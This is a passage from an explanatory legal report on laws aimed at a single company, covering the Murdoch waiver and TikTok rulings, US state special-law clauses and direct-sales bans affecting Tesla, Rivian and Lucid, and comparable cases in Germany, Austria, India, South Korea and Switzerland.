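Murdoch's company News America owned the *New York Post* and the *Boston Herald*. When his television company bought stations in the same cities, the FCC gave him two years to comply in New York and eighteen months in Boston.

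In December 1987 Congress passed a 471-page spending bill. One clause on page 34 stopped the FCC from using its money to repeal or re-examine the ownership rule. The last eighteen words of the clause also stopped the FCC from extending "current grants of temporary waivers". Murdoch held the only two waivers in force. Senator Hollings had sponsored the clause, with Senator Kennedy's encouragement. Nobody had discussed it in committee or on the floor of either chamber, and only a few legislators knew about it.

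In January 1988 the FCC refused Murdoch's request for more time, and he sued. He sold the *Post* while the case was pending, which left only the Boston waiver in dispute. In *News America Publishing, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988), the D.C. Circuit struck down the eighteen words. Judge Williams wrote the opinion, and he later wrote the first BellSouth ruling.

The FCC wanted the court to use rational basis review, which Williams called so casual that "validity is virtually assured". He gave two reasons for holding the government to a stricter standard.

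The first was the risk of censorship. If a law burdens one publisher and ignores others that do the same, there is reason to suspect that legislators dislike what it prints. The Supreme Court had recently acted on this suspicion by striking down two state taxes. Minnesota had taxed ink and paper but exempted the first $100,000 worth, so only a handful of large newspapers paid. Arkansas had taxed general magazines but not religious, professional, trade or sports ones. The Court struck down the Minnesota tax without finding that legislators had meant to censor anyone.

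The second was political, because a burden on one publisher makes far fewer enemies than a burden on every publisher. Williams quoted Justice Jackson's 1949 warning that officials who can pick out a few targets escape the "political retribution" that a general law would bring.

The FCC replied that courts give the government more leeway to regulate broadcasting because frequencies are limited, and that the Supreme Court had upheld the ownership rule in 1978. Williams accepted the extra leeway, but noted that the ownership rule applied to every owner, while the clause applied to a closed class of one. He declined to choose an exact standard, saying only that the government needed something more than "minimum rationality".

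The clause failed even that modest test. The FCC suggested that Congress had wanted to stop a string of temporary waivers from turning into a permanent one. If so, the clause did very little about it:

- Any other publisher could still get a new waiver and then an extension. If Murdoch sold his Boston station to the *Boston Globe*, the *Globe* could ask for the extra time that he could not.
- A broadcaster with four years left on its licence could buy a newspaper and automatically receive a four-year waiver, twice as long as Murdoch's longest.

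The only apparent difference between Murdoch and everyone else was that his waivers happened to be in force on the day the bill passed. Because speech was at stake, Williams rejected the argument that Congress was dealing with the problem one step at a time.

Judge Robinson dissented. He agreed that the government needed a somewhat better reason than usual but thought it had one. House members had been pressing the FCC about waivers since 1985. Nobody else had a request pending, and earlier waivers had lasted at least eighteen months, so Congress had time to write a permanent rule before another owner needed an extension. Robinson also accused the majority of using a stricter test than it admitted.

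His accusation seems fair, since Williams did fault Congress for passing over alternatives it could easily have chosen, but his defence of the clause is less convincing. Later waivers may have posed no immediate threat, as he said, but Congress could easily have covered them by leaving out the word "current". The clause would then have stopped Murdoch and anyone else who asked for an extension that year.

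Murdoch won only the right to apply for an extension. The FCC had to consider his request under its usual standards, and the court gave no opinion on whether he deserved it.

### TikTok's special characteristics

TikTok relied mainly on the Murdoch case for its equal protection claim. In the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), Judge Ginsburg accepted that a law burdening a single publisher or broadcaster needs more than minimal rationality. But he had already found that the act survived strict scrutiny on the speech claim because it served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. The equal protection claim therefore failed too.

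Ginsburg also distinguished the two cases on their facts. Only timing had set Murdoch apart from other owners, but the government had presented evidence of two risks specific to TikTok: China could use it to collect Americans' data and to secretly influence what they saw. Naming TikTok let Congress deal with those risks promptly, while the act's general provisions let the president deal with similar apps later.

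He added that TikTok had received more process than a company designated by the president would get. In 2021 and 2022, its representatives had at least fourteen meetings or calls with officials about a possible security agreement. A company designated under the general provisions is guaranteed only a public notice and a report to Congress. The comparison slightly overstates TikTok's advantage, because the talks were with the executive branch and did not bind Congress. It does show that legislators had studied TikTok's case, and no one could claim they did the same before writing the eighteen words about Murdoch.

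The Supreme Court took up only the speech claim, so Ginsburg's ruling on equal protection still stands. But the justices still had to consider the question of singling out, because TikTok argued that a law aimed at one speaker deserves strict scrutiny.

The Supreme Court decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, one week after the hearing, and no justice voted to strike down the act. The unsigned opinion assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The Court had never treated a rule about who controls a company as a direct regulation of speech, but closing a platform with 170 million American users would limit what those users could say and watch.

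The Court then applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny applies to laws based on the content of speech. The Court found that the act was not based on content, because TikTok could not have escaped it by publishing different videos and because protecting users' data has nothing to do with what the videos say.

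A law that favours some speakers over others can also trigger strict scrutiny if the preference reflects a view about content. It does not if "some special characteristic" of the speaker justifies the difference. The Court found such characteristics in TikTok's scale, its exposure to control by a foreign adversary and the amount of sensitive data it collected.

TikTok and its users argued that other apps could collect just as much data. The Court replied that the government need not solve a whole problem at once. Williams had rejected that answer in Murdoch's case, but the government had a better reason for starting with the company in TikTok's case. TikTok and its users also proposed alternatives, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing, but under intermediate scrutiny the government did not have to choose the option that restricted speech least.

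The fear of secret manipulation was harder to separate from content. The Court avoided the problem by concluding that Congress would have passed the act even if protecting data had been its only reason. It noted that the House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data, and that no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk to data.

Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, doubted that the act was neutral about content. He wrote that what the government called covert manipulation could also be called "editorial discretion". He still voted to uphold the act because he found the danger to Americans' data compelling and the alternatives inadequate. Justice Sotomayor joined most of the opinion but thought the Court should have said plainly that the First Amendment applied.

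The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. A government defending such a law could use the same method, but it would need evidence about the new target. Showing that the company is large and holds a lot of data probably wouldn't be enough, because the Court described data collection as common practice and seems to have relied mostly on foreign control. A company that isn't in the business of speech may get less review. A law singling out a seller of money orders, for example, would get only rational basis review under *Dukes*.

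### Can a company win by proving hostility?

Murdoch also argued that Congress had acted out of spite, and he had some evidence. The *Herald* had criticised Kennedy. Senator Weicker, whom Murdoch's press had attacked, called Murdoch the "No. 1 dirt bag owner" of any media in the country. Williams thought the record might support an inference of censorship, but he didn't rule on it because the clause was unconstitutional on other grounds. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court said it was especially wary of examining the motives behind an act with such broad support in both parties.

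Disney's lawsuit against Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, depended on why the state had acted. Legislators had voted to dissolve the company's special district, then decided to keep it but let the governor appoint its board. Disney argued that the state had punished it for criticising a law on what schools may teach.

In *Disney v. DeSantis* (2024), Judge Allen Winsor of the federal district court in northern Florida dismissed Disney's suit. He held that Disney lacked standing to sue the governor. He rejected its claim against the district's new board because a company can't overturn a law that is constitutional on its face on free speech grounds by showing that legislators passed it for a bad reason. The laws regulated how a district was governed and did not restrict what anyone could say, so it made no difference that a sponsor had openly spoken of targeting one company.

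This rule goes back to 1968, when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on destroying military draft cards. The Court reasoned that legislators vote for the same bill for many reasons, so one legislator's speech is little evidence of why the others voted for it. Striking down a law because of such speeches would also achieve little, since the legislature could pass the same text again and speak more carefully.

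The opposing view is that retaliation does the same harm whether it comes from an official or a legislature. If a regulator cancelled a company's permit because of its political statements, the company could sue. Under Winsor's approach, legislators could do something similar by passing a statute with neutral wording. Legislatures are more likely to choose such wording if they know judges will consider nothing else.

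Judges consider a law's purpose in some free speech cases. In its TikTok opinion, the Supreme Court repeated the rule that a law counts as content-based if the government adopted it out of disagreement with a message. Disney's difficulty was that this rule applies to laws regulating speech, and Florida had regulated a district that managed roads and land.

Murdoch's case offered a way to challenge such a law without proving motive. Williams compared the clause with its supposed purpose and found that they didn't match, without inferring anything about what senators felt. That method depends on a court looking closely at the law, which Williams did because the clause burdened a broadcaster. Had Winsor looked as closely at Florida's laws, the state would have had to explain why Disney's district needed a new board when others did not. Disney settled with the state before an appeals court could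 decide whether Florida owed that explanation.

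## What limits state laws aimed at one company?

State constitutions are often stricter than the federal one about laws written for a single party. Roughly 37 of them restrict special legislation, according to *State Substantive and Procedural Constraints on Local Preemption Legislation* (Davidson 2017), a memo for lawyers who defend cities against state legislatures. A company can also challenge a state law on federal grounds, some of which apply whether or not the law singles it out.

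Most state clauses resemble Missouri's, which lists 29 subjects that special laws may not cover, such as liens, divorces and the regulation of manufacturing. It also forbids a special law wherever a general one could apply. California and Illinois have only the second rule, and a few states have only a list. In some states, including Florida and Pennsylvania, the legislature may still pass certain special laws if it gives public notice or approves them by a supermajority.

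### Open and closed classes

A court first decides whether the law is special. One test is whether the class the law covers is closed. The usual example is a law for cities whose population fell within a certain range at one census, because a city that grows into the range later is not covered.

State courts disagree about how realistic the chance must be that others will come to fit a law's criteria. In 1999 Missouri's highest court upheld statutes that in practice picked out one place, because their criteria, such as population, could change. Florida's highest court was more demanding in 2007, in a case involving the Gulfstream Park racetrack. It struck down a statute that stopped thoroughbred racetracks from taking bets on races at other tracks in any area with three or more horse-racing permit holders within 25 miles of each other. Others could in theory have come to fit that description,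 but the court saw no reasonable possibility that the conditions would arise anywhere else in the state. Laws that apply above a threshold, including state laws on large AI developers, are therefore probably safer under Missouri's approach than under Florida's.

Another test is whether the feature that defines the class is related to the law's purpose. Davidson's example is an Arizona law that made it a crime for minors to carry guns in public places, but only in counties of at least 500,000 people. A law that fails either test is presumptively unconstitutional, and the state must then give a substantial reason for leaving everyone else out.

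This sounds much tougher than rational basis review, but several states, including California and Illinois, treat the question much like an equal protection question. Ohio requires general laws to operate uniformly, and its courts accept a law that covers only one case if it could cover similar cases in the future.

Nobody seems to have counted how often companies win under these clauses. Davidson finds that the clauses have rarely protected cities, and courts generally presume that a statute is valid. The clauses can also hurt businesses. In 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court used its state's clause to strike down a cap on injury damages, which had limited what companies could owe. Idaho's highest court upheld a similar cap three years later.

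### Bans that caught Tesla

Car sales have produced the clearest modern test of these ideas. From the 1930s General Motors, Ford and Chrysler forced their independent dealers to buy cars they couldn't sell, and could end a dealer's contract at will. A manufacturer could also let a dealer build up the brand locally, then open its own shop and undercut the dealer. Many states, including Wisconsin in 1993, responded by banning manufacturers from selling to the public.

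Those bans were general laws against a real abuse, manufacturers' mistreatment of their dealers. Tesla had no dealers, but the wording often covered its direct sales anyway. The Badger Project's *Wisconsin bans auto manufacturers from selling to the public* (2025) cites a 2020–21 count in which 17 states barred direct sales, 18 allowed them, and the rest were in between. By March 2026 Tesla still could not sell directly in about 14 states, according to the trade site Electrek.

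Some legislatures acted after Tesla had arrived. Michigan's car dealers initiated a bill that, according to Fortune (2017), "effectively bans Tesla" from direct sales, and the governor signed it in October 2014. Tesla sued in 2016 and settled in 2020. It may now run showrooms in Michigan and do repairs there through a subsidiary, but ownership of each car must pass to the buyer in another state.

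Since 2017, Louisiana has barred carmakers from selling directly to consumers. Tesla sued in August 2022, and a trial judge dismissed the case the next year. Scarcella and Jin, in *Tesla loses bid to overturn Louisiana's ban on direct car sales*, quote the judge's view that the ban "applies equally to all manufacturers" and that Tesla had alleged no facts showing hostility towards the company. That reasoning makes a broadly worded ban much harder for a company to challenge, even if the sponsors had that company in mind.

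Tesla had a better argument about who enforced the law. Some members of Louisiana's Motor Vehicle Commission were associated with rival dealerships, and Tesla accused them of exploiting their control over its business. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit voted 2–1 to revive Tesla's due process and antitrust claims but not its equal protection claim (CBT News, *Federal appeals court revives Tesla's legal battle against Louisiana's ban*). The Supreme Court declined to step in, and Tesla settled in July 2025. The motion to dismiss described the claims as "fully and finally resolved", according to Claims Journal (2025), while the officials maintained that they had simply done their jobs. No court decided whether the commission had been biased. The equal protection ruling still binds federal judges in Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi.

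### Exemptions for Tesla alone

Ohio instead protected its dealers with a law that made an exception for Tesla. Tesla got a licence in about 2013 and opened two dealerships. The state's dealers sued and lost, then lobbied for a new law. According to a court complaint by Rivian (2025), the 2014 act requires the registrar of motor vehicles to refuse a dealer's licence to any manufacturer except one that was already selling cars in the state on 1 January 2014, which may own up to three dealerships. A legislative research office wrote more bluntly that the bill let Tesla keep its two dealerships and open a third, "but prohibits any other manufacturer" from getting a licence.

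Georgia did much the same in 2015. Its exemption lets a manufacturer have five dealerships if it makes only zero-emission vehicles, has never used a franchised dealer in the state, and was selling there on 1 January 2015. Justice Colvin (2026), in *Lucid Group USA, Inc. v. State of Georgia*, noted that nobody on appeal seemed to dispute that the class "could only ever include" Tesla. A past date closes the class more effectively than Maryland's cap on licences, because no later company can meet it.

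### What happened when Rivian and Lucid arrived

Rivian and Lucid also make only electric vehicles and sell them without dealers. They could not use the Tesla exemptions, so they lobbied legislatures and sued states.

Rivian and Lucid had asked for years to be included in Tesla's exemption in Washington state, but dealers lobbied heavily against it. Then Rivian announced that it would spend millions on a ballot measure in autumn 2026, which would have allowed direct sales broadly, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Tesla loses Washington loophole as Rivian, Lucid score direct deals* (2026). The dealers agreed to a compromise because their greatest fear was that the carmakers they already worked with would start selling directly to customers. The governor signed the new law in March 2026, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Liias bill expanding direct electric vehicle sales in Washington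 signed into law*. It allows direct sales by makers of purely electric cars that had 300 vehicles registered in the state before 1 January 2026. Only Tesla, Rivian and Lucid qualify.

Washington's law still allows only a closed group of companies, now three, to sell directly, so the next electric carmaker to reach the state will be barred from doing so, as Rivian once was. Each unlawful sale carries a $10,000 penalty, and under the law's text the permission should apply "narrowly", as Sidley's *Washington State Allows Direct Sales of Electric Vehicles* notes. A lobbyist for Honda complained that electric-only brands were getting an unfair advantage over companies tied to dealers.

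Illinois licensed Rivian and Lucid in 2021 without needing a new statute, and a judge threw out the dealers' challenge in December 2022, according to Seyfarth's *Court Rules that Rivian and Lucid May Sell Vehicles Direct to Consumers* (2023).

Georgia refused Lucid a licence, and Lucid sued in state court. It argued that the exemption for Tesla was a special law, and that the ban denied it due process and equal protection under the state constitution. The trial judge dismissed all the claims. On the special-law claim, the judge reasoned that a law can be general even if it applies in only one instance, and that if the exemption were invalid, the remedy would be to stop enforcing it, which would not help Lucid.

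An unusual amendment to Georgia's constitution complicated the other claims. Georgia's courts had struck down several earlier dealer laws, so in 1992 voters gave the legislature power to regulate car sales, "notwithstanding" the due process and equal protection clauses, "in order to prevent" fraud and other abuses. The trial judge read "in order to prevent" as a statement of purpose that didn't limit that power. On 17 February 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the amendment shields a law only if the legislature passed it to prevent such abuses. It told the lower court to determine whether the legislature had done so.

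The court also let Lucid challenge the exemption as a special law because the line it draws might be arbitrary given the act's purpose, according to the law firm BFKN's *Recent Georgia Supreme Court Decision Represents Latest Authority*. The ban itself counted as a general law, as Buchalter's *Lucid Group USA, Inc. v. State* (2026) explains. The case has returned to the trial court, where Lucid can still pursue its main arguments.

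The trial judge's point about remedies still holds. If Lucid wins only on the special-law clause, a court may well cancel Tesla's exemption, and then neither company could sell directly in Georgia. To open a shop, Lucid probably has to defeat the ban on direct sales too. Special-law clauses are therefore less useful to a competitor of a favoured company than to a company that a law burdens alone.

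Rivian avoided this problem when it sued Ohio in August 2025. It uses the Tesla exemption as evidence that the ban makes no sense when applied to Rivian, and expressly states in its complaint that it does not claim the exemption is unconstitutional. Rivian may repair, rent out and auction its vehicles in Ohio, and may deliver cars there that it sold from a dealership in another state, but it may not complete a sale in Ohio. Rivian sued in federal court on federal due process and equal protection grounds, since federal judges generally can't order state officials to obey a state constitution.

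A recent ruling on a Texas law shows how hard it is to win such a challenge. Texas has long banned manufacturers from selling cars directly to customers, and in 2021 it told Lucid that it could not sell from its shop in Plano. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the company on 4 September 2026 in *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston*. Judge Higginbotham wrote that the law treated all manufacturers as one class, and that preventing a company from controlling both production and retail was a good enough reason for it.

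Higginbotham also wrote a separate opinion doubting his own ruling. He thought the original reason for the ban did not apply because Lucid had no dealers to exploit, and that protecting other companies' dealers from competition was not a legitimate purpose by itself. He also thought direct sales could lower prices by removing the dealer's markup. Chief Judge Elrod had similar doubts. Both ruled as they did because they considered themselves bound by the court's 2024 decision on Tesla.

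Judges in Ohio answer to a different appeals court, so the Texas ruling does not bind them. Rivian can also point out that Ohio already lets one company, Tesla, do exactly what Rivian wants to do, which Lucid could not say of Texas. But the Supreme Court allowed something similar in 1976, when it let New Orleans exempt its two longest-serving pushcart vendors from a ban. Rivian's best reply is that Ohio went beyond protecting an existing business by letting Tesla open a third dealership.

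### Maryland and Wal-Mart

Maryland's Fair Share Health Care Fund Act failed on different grounds. The legislature passed it over Governor Ehrlich's veto in January 2006. Four employers had 10,000 or more workers in the state, but only Wal-Mart would have had to pay under the act. Johns Hopkins University, as a non-profit, had to spend only 6% of payroll on health insurance and already did. The supermarket chain Giant Food, whose workforce was unionised, already spent more than the 8% required of businesses. The defence company Northrop Grumman benefited from a clause that let employers exclude pay above the state's median household income from the calculation. Wal-Mart's payments would have gone into a fund for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes.

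The Retail Industry Leaders Association, a trade group to which Wal-Mart belonged, sued in federal court. In July 2006 the trial judge rejected the claim that the act violated equal protection but struck it down on other grounds. In January 2007 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, agreed with that result by two votes to one in *Retail Industry Leaders Association v. Fielder*.

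The court held that the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) preempted Maryland's act. ERISA displaces state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, so that a company with workers in many states can run one plan for all of them. Maryland argued that its act did not interfere with plans, because Wal-Mart could pay the state instead of spending more on health insurance. Judge Niemeyer thought no sensible employer would choose that, since money paid to the state would buy the company nothing, while the same money spent on insurance would help it recruit and keep staff. In his view, the act in effect set how much Wal-Mart had to put into its benefit plan. Judge Michael dissented because he thought the choice was real and that Maryland was entitled to deal with its rising Medicaid costs.

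Niemeyer's reasoning did not depend on the act targeting Wal-Mart. Widening the act to cover every employer in Maryland would have interfered with more benefit plans and left it at least as vulnerable under federal law, even though widening is the usual way to fix a special law.

Courts also read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as barring states from discriminating against trade from other states or burdening it excessively. In 1977, Georgia's Supreme Court used this rule against a law that limited the number of franchised dealers, and so limited the market open to manufacturers from other states. Amazon used the same argument against New York's sales tax law, without success.

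The rule against discrimination protects a single targeted company less than it seems to. In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers and refiners from running petrol stations. Maryland had no producers or refiners of its own, so the whole burden fell on companies from other states. The Court still found no discrimination, because out-of-state companies that only sold petrol could compete on the same terms as local ones.

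## How have such laws fared outside the United States?

Under Article 19(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, a law that restricts a basic right "must apply generally and not merely to a single case". The US Constitution has no such express rule. By March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had never voided a law for breaking the German rule, according to *Einzelfallgesetze* (2009), a briefing from the German parliament's research service. Companies in Germany and elsewhere have had more success with arguments about property, treaties and procedure.

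### What Germany's rule allows

The main precedent concerned Rheinische Stahlwerke, or Rheinstahl, an industrial group in Essen. Since 1951 German coal and steel companies have had to give workers and shareholders equal numbers of seats on the supervisory board, which oversees managers. A neutral member holds the deciding vote. A 1956 act extended this system to parent companies whose groups made more than half their turnover from coal and steel, and let a group leave the system after two consecutive financial years below that level. By 1969 the act covered only three groups.

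Rheinstahl absorbed the Henschel engineering companies, and coal and steel fell to 45.4% of its turnover in 1965 and 39.7% in 1966. It was about to leave the system, so in April 1967 parliament changed the two years to five and applied the change to the financial year that included 31 December 1966. The amendment named no company but became known as "Lex Rheinstahl", from the Latin "lex", meaning "law".

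A shareholder went to court, and in 1969 the Constitutional Court upheld the amendment. It held that a law is general if nobody can tell from its abstract wording exactly how many cases it will cover, or which ones, even if a single case prompted it. The five-year rule met this test because it could affect other groups later. The court had used similar reasoning in 1961 about a rule for pharmacies in railway stations. Legislators had discussed a Frankfurt pharmacy by name, but they knew of plans for another in Nuremberg, and the rule would apply to any that opened later.

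The judges added that the amendment would have been valid even as a disguised single-case law, but they disagreed about why. The majority thought Article 19(1) protected only rights that the Basic Law expressly lets statutes restrict, and that the rights at stake were not among them. The minority read the article as a form of equal treatment, under which parliament may not arbitrarily pick one case out of several similar ones but may regulate a unique case if it has objective reasons.

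The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) later adopted the minority's reading in a ruling on nuclear power. That reading leads to much the same result as the US Supreme Court's reasoning in Nixon's case. A German company that a law singles out therefore has to show that others are in the same position and that parliament had no good reason to leave them out.

The amendment kept Rheinstahl in the system for only a few more years. In 1969, coal and steel made up less than half of its turnover for the fifth year running, although most of the supervisory board refused to accept the auditor's figures. In 1999, the court struck down parts of the special coal and steel rules in a case about the Mannesmann group, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The court based its decision on unequal treatment and again rejected the complaint that the rules were a single-case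 law.

Article 19(1), the ban on single-case laws, may not apply to expropriation, the harshest kind of single-company law. In 2009 the German parliament was working on an act that would let the state expropriate banks to protect financial stability. Politicians and journalists associated it almost entirely with one bank, Hypo Real Estate, which the text did not mention. According to the Bundestag briefing, the prevailing view is that a separate article governs expropriation, so the ban doesn't apply.

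### Nuclear plants and the right to property

The 2016 ruling shows that a German company can still win something by challenging such a law. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament set a fixed shutdown date for each nuclear power plant in Germany. The plants belonged to a handful of energy companies, and several of them challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. The court rejected their argument from Article 19(1) because the law covered every remaining plant.

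Their property claim partly succeeded. In 2002 parliament had set how much electricity each plant could still produce before closing. Under the new closing dates, Vattenfall and RWE could not use up their allotments, while competitors could. Together they lost between 81,000 and 88,000 gigawatt-hours, roughly what one plant produces in eight and a half years. The court saw no adequate reason for this disadvantage and noted that parliament could have avoided it by staggering the dates differently.

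The German Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) left the nuclear phase-out law and its shutdown dates in force while giving parliament until 30 June 2018 to write new provisions. The companies also had a claim for investments they made after parliament extended the plants' lives in late 2010 and before it reversed course. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, but the plants still closed.

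### A bank's creditors in Austria

Austria's parliament went further in 2014, with a law that cancelled debts. The bank Hypo Alpe Adria had expanded with the help of guarantees from its home province, Carinthia, and the federal government nationalised it in 2009 to prevent its collapse. One of the acts passed to wind it down named the bank in its title, which the judgment of the Austrian Constitutional Court (2015) gives as a federal act on restructuring measures for "HYPO ALPE ADRIA BANK INTERNATIONAL AG".

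The act dealt with subordinated debt, which ranks behind a bank's other debts if the bank fails. Once the financial regulator issued an order, subordinated claims that matured before 30 June 2019 expired, along with the Carinthian guarantees behind them. Those creditors might recover money only if assets remained after the winding-down. Creditors whose subordinated debt matured later lost nothing under the act.

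The court turned away challenges from banks, funds and insurers on procedural grounds, but members of parliament and a regional court in Klagenfurt were able to bring the case. On 3 July 2015 it annulled the whole act, and the Austrian Constitutional Court's *Legal expiration of substitute claims and public liabilities* (2015) explains why. The judges accepted much of the government's case, though. They agreed that restructuring the bank was in the public interest, that creditors of a failing bank may have to take losses, and that subordinated creditors may be treated worse than ordinary ones. The judges also let the federal government keep its own claims because it had already put in more than €5 billion.

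The judges struck down the act because it treated subordinated creditors differently according to when their debts matured. The government had defended the cut-off date as a way to wind the bank down in good order, but the bank failed anyway, so the date no longer justified the unequal treatment. The judges also saw no reason to cancel this small group's guarantees while other creditors kept theirs. They held that a province may not retroactively invalidate its guarantees, even if it plainly cannot afford them. Carinthia's remaining guarantees came to about €10.2 billion.

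The court considered whether the law distributed losses fairly among the people it affected. It evidently did not object to the law naming a single bank, since it upheld a companion act on winding down the same bank. The ruling put €800 million back on the books of Heta, as the bank was now called, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2015). The court allowed no time to repair the law, so the law lapsed at once.

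The creditors weren't paid immediately, because the regulator had already frozen Heta's payments in March 2015 under a general law on failing banks. In 2016 most creditors accepted an offer, financed through a Carinthian fund, worth about 90 cents on the euro for ordinary debt and about half that for subordinated debt. The general law therefore affected what they received more than the special one did.

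### India's tax on a sale that had already happened

Vodafone won in court before India's legislature acted. In 2007 the British telecom group paid about $11 billion for a Cayman Islands company that held the Hong Kong group Hutchison's stake in an Indian mobile operator. Buyer and seller were both foreign. India's tax authority said that the sale had in effect transferred Indian assets, that Hutchison owed tax on its gain, and that Vodafone should have withheld the tax from the price. It demanded more than $2 billion. In January 2012 India's Supreme Court ruled for Vodafone because the law at the time taxed the transfer of assets in India, and a share in a Cayman company was not an asset in India.

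Parliament changed the law within months. The Finance Act 2012 provided that shares in a foreign company "shall always be deemed to have been situated in India" if they derive their value substantially from Indian assets. The provision applied retroactively from 1962, when the income tax act took effect, and another clause validated past tax demands despite any court judgment. The Act did not name Vodafone, and the government called the change a clarification.

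Parliament aimed the amendment at Vodafone, and its wording fitted that company's deal exactly, but it also covered other deals. The tax authority eventually made demands in 17 cases. The best known concerned Cairn Energy, a Scottish oil company that had reorganised its Indian business in 2006 before selling shares in it on the Indian stock market. Cairn had not been in dispute with India over the reorganisation when the law was amended. In 2015 the authority demanded about $1.6 billion, then seized and sold most of Cairn's remaining shares in the business and kept Cairn's dividends.

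India had a reasonable case for taxing such sales in future, since a foreign owner could otherwise avoid Indian tax by selling a holding company instead of the business. An expert committee that the government set up in 2012 objected mainly to applying the tax retroactively, which it thought a government should do only in the rarest cases.

Both companies turned to investment treaties, which let foreign investors take a state to international arbitration. In September 2020 a tribunal found that India had breached its treaty duty to treat Vodafone fairly, and ordered it to drop the demand. In December another tribunal awarded Cairn $1.2 billion plus interest and costs. India contested both awards. Cairn began looking for Indian state property abroad to seize, and in July 2021 obtained court orders freezing about twenty properties in Paris.

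The next month India's parliament passed a law cancelling tax demands on indirect transfers made before 28 May 2012, when the Finance Act became law. Companies had to drop their cases and give up any claim to interest and costs. India said it would refund about ₹81 billion, nearly all of it to Cairn, which received about $1.06 billion in early 2022 but gave up years of interest that a tribunal had awarded it.

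India removed only the retroactive part of its rule on indirect transfers, which still applies to sales after May 2012, so accounts of a "repeal" overstate the change. Not every company could repeat Vodafone's victory, because India began ending most of its older investment treaties in 2016. An Indian company in Vodafone's position would have had no treaty to invoke.

### A van service in South Korea

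South Korea's legislature also acted soon after a court victory, but it changed the rules only for the future. Korean law barred car rental companies from supplying drivers except with vans that had 11 to 15 seats, an exception officials had meant to help tourism. Tada, a ride service that started in October 2018, used the exception to rent passengers 11-seat vans with drivers for short city trips through a phone app. It did not need taxi licences, which are limited in number and which drivers often buy from one another at high prices.

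Taxi drivers protested, and prosecutors charged the heads of Tada's operator and its parent company with running an illegal taxi business. A Seoul court acquitted them on 19 February 2020. On 6 March the National Assembly amended the law so that a rental company could rent out such a van with a driver only for tourism, and only if the customer hired it for at least six hours or picked it up or returned it at an airport or port.

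Koreans called the amendment the "Tada ban law", although it named no company and a few smaller services used the same exception. Legislators had identified what made Tada's business possible and removed it. The service had about 1,500 vans and 1.7 million users when it closed its main business in April 2020, a year before the new restriction took effect.

Tada's operator complained to the Constitutional Court that the law violated its freedom to do business. The judges unanimously rejected the complaint in June 2021. They reasoned that the vans competed with taxis without following the rules for taxis, that the state could act to keep passenger transport orderly and fair, and that the operator had time to adapt. An American court would probably have reached the same result under rational basis review.

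The amendment protected taxi owners, but it also created a legal category for app-based transport companies, which could operate with a permit if they paid into a fund. This did little for Tada, whose model depended on not needing a taxi licence. Tada returned as a service using licensed taxis, and the financial technology company behind the Toss app bought a majority stake in 2021. In June 2023, three years after the original service ended, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals, confirming that the service had been legal.

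### The German publishers' right

Germany's 2013 law on press excerpts failed on a point of procedure. German newspaper publishers wanted a share of what Google earned by showing headlines and short extracts from their articles. The law gave them an exclusive right, for one year after publication, to make their material available online for commercial purposes. It applied only to commercial search engines and services that process content in a similar way, and anyone could still freely use individual words and "smallest text excerpts". Critics called the law "Lex Google" because Google handled the vast majority of German searches, though the law could also apply to smaller search engines and news aggregators.

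The collecting society VG Media, which represented Axel Springer and other publishers, at first asked for up to 11% of the revenue that search engines earned from the excerpts. Google refused to pay and in 2014 announced that it would stop showing excerpts from those publishers unless they let it do so for free. Axel Springer went without the excerpts for two weeks. It reported that visits from Google's search results fell by nearly 40% and visits from Google News by nearly 80%, and then gave Google a free licence. Technology companies later found other ways to reduce the effect of platform payment laws in Canada and South Korea.

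VG Media continued with a damages claim in Berlin, where the judges noticed that Germany had not sent the European Commission a draft of the law before adopting it. An EU directive required member states to do this for certain technical rules, including rules aimed specifically at online services. On 12 September 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany should have notified the Commission and that the law could not be enforced against a private party.

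A broader law might not have required notification, because the duty covers rules specifically aimed at online services, not copyright rules that affect websites only incidentally. The drafters brought the law within the directive by narrowing it to search engines and similar services. Germany could have avoided the problem by notifying the European Commission and waiting a few months. By 2019 the failure to notify no longer mattered much, since an EU directive adopted that spring had given press publishers a similar right in every member state. Germany passed a new law in 2021 to implement it.

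### Switzerland and its one global bank

The Swiss parliament is considering a law that in effect concerns one bank. After Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, UBS took it over with state support, leaving Switzerland with a single global bank that is very large for the country's economy. The government wants UBS to be able to survive losses abroad, or sell its foreign businesses in a crisis.

The bill concerns how all systemically important banks, meaning those whose failure would damage the whole economy, finance their stakes in foreign subsidiaries. The other Swiss banks in this category do nearly all their business at home, so the cost falls on UBS. Swiss media therefore call the bill "Lex UBS", as in Manser (2026), *Kommission bestätigt bei «Lex UBS» Eigenkapital von 90 Prozent*.

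The government proposed that a bank should back 100% of the value of these stakes with common equity tier 1 (CET1), which is mostly shareholders' own money. If a subsidiary worth $10 billion became worthless, the parent would lose capital it had set aside for that risk. With a 90% requirement, other funding could cover up to $1 billion of the stake.

UBS preferred to meet part of the requirement with AT1 bonds, which a bank can write off or turn into shares in a crisis and which usually cost it less than equity. A committee of the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, softened the government's plan in August 2026. Sergio Ermotti, UBS's chief executive, said that using AT1 bonds for some of the requirement would be "bearable", according to Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026). trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*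 (2026) reports that the full chamber voted 29 to 16 on 23 September for 90% in CET1, as a minority of the committee had proposed.

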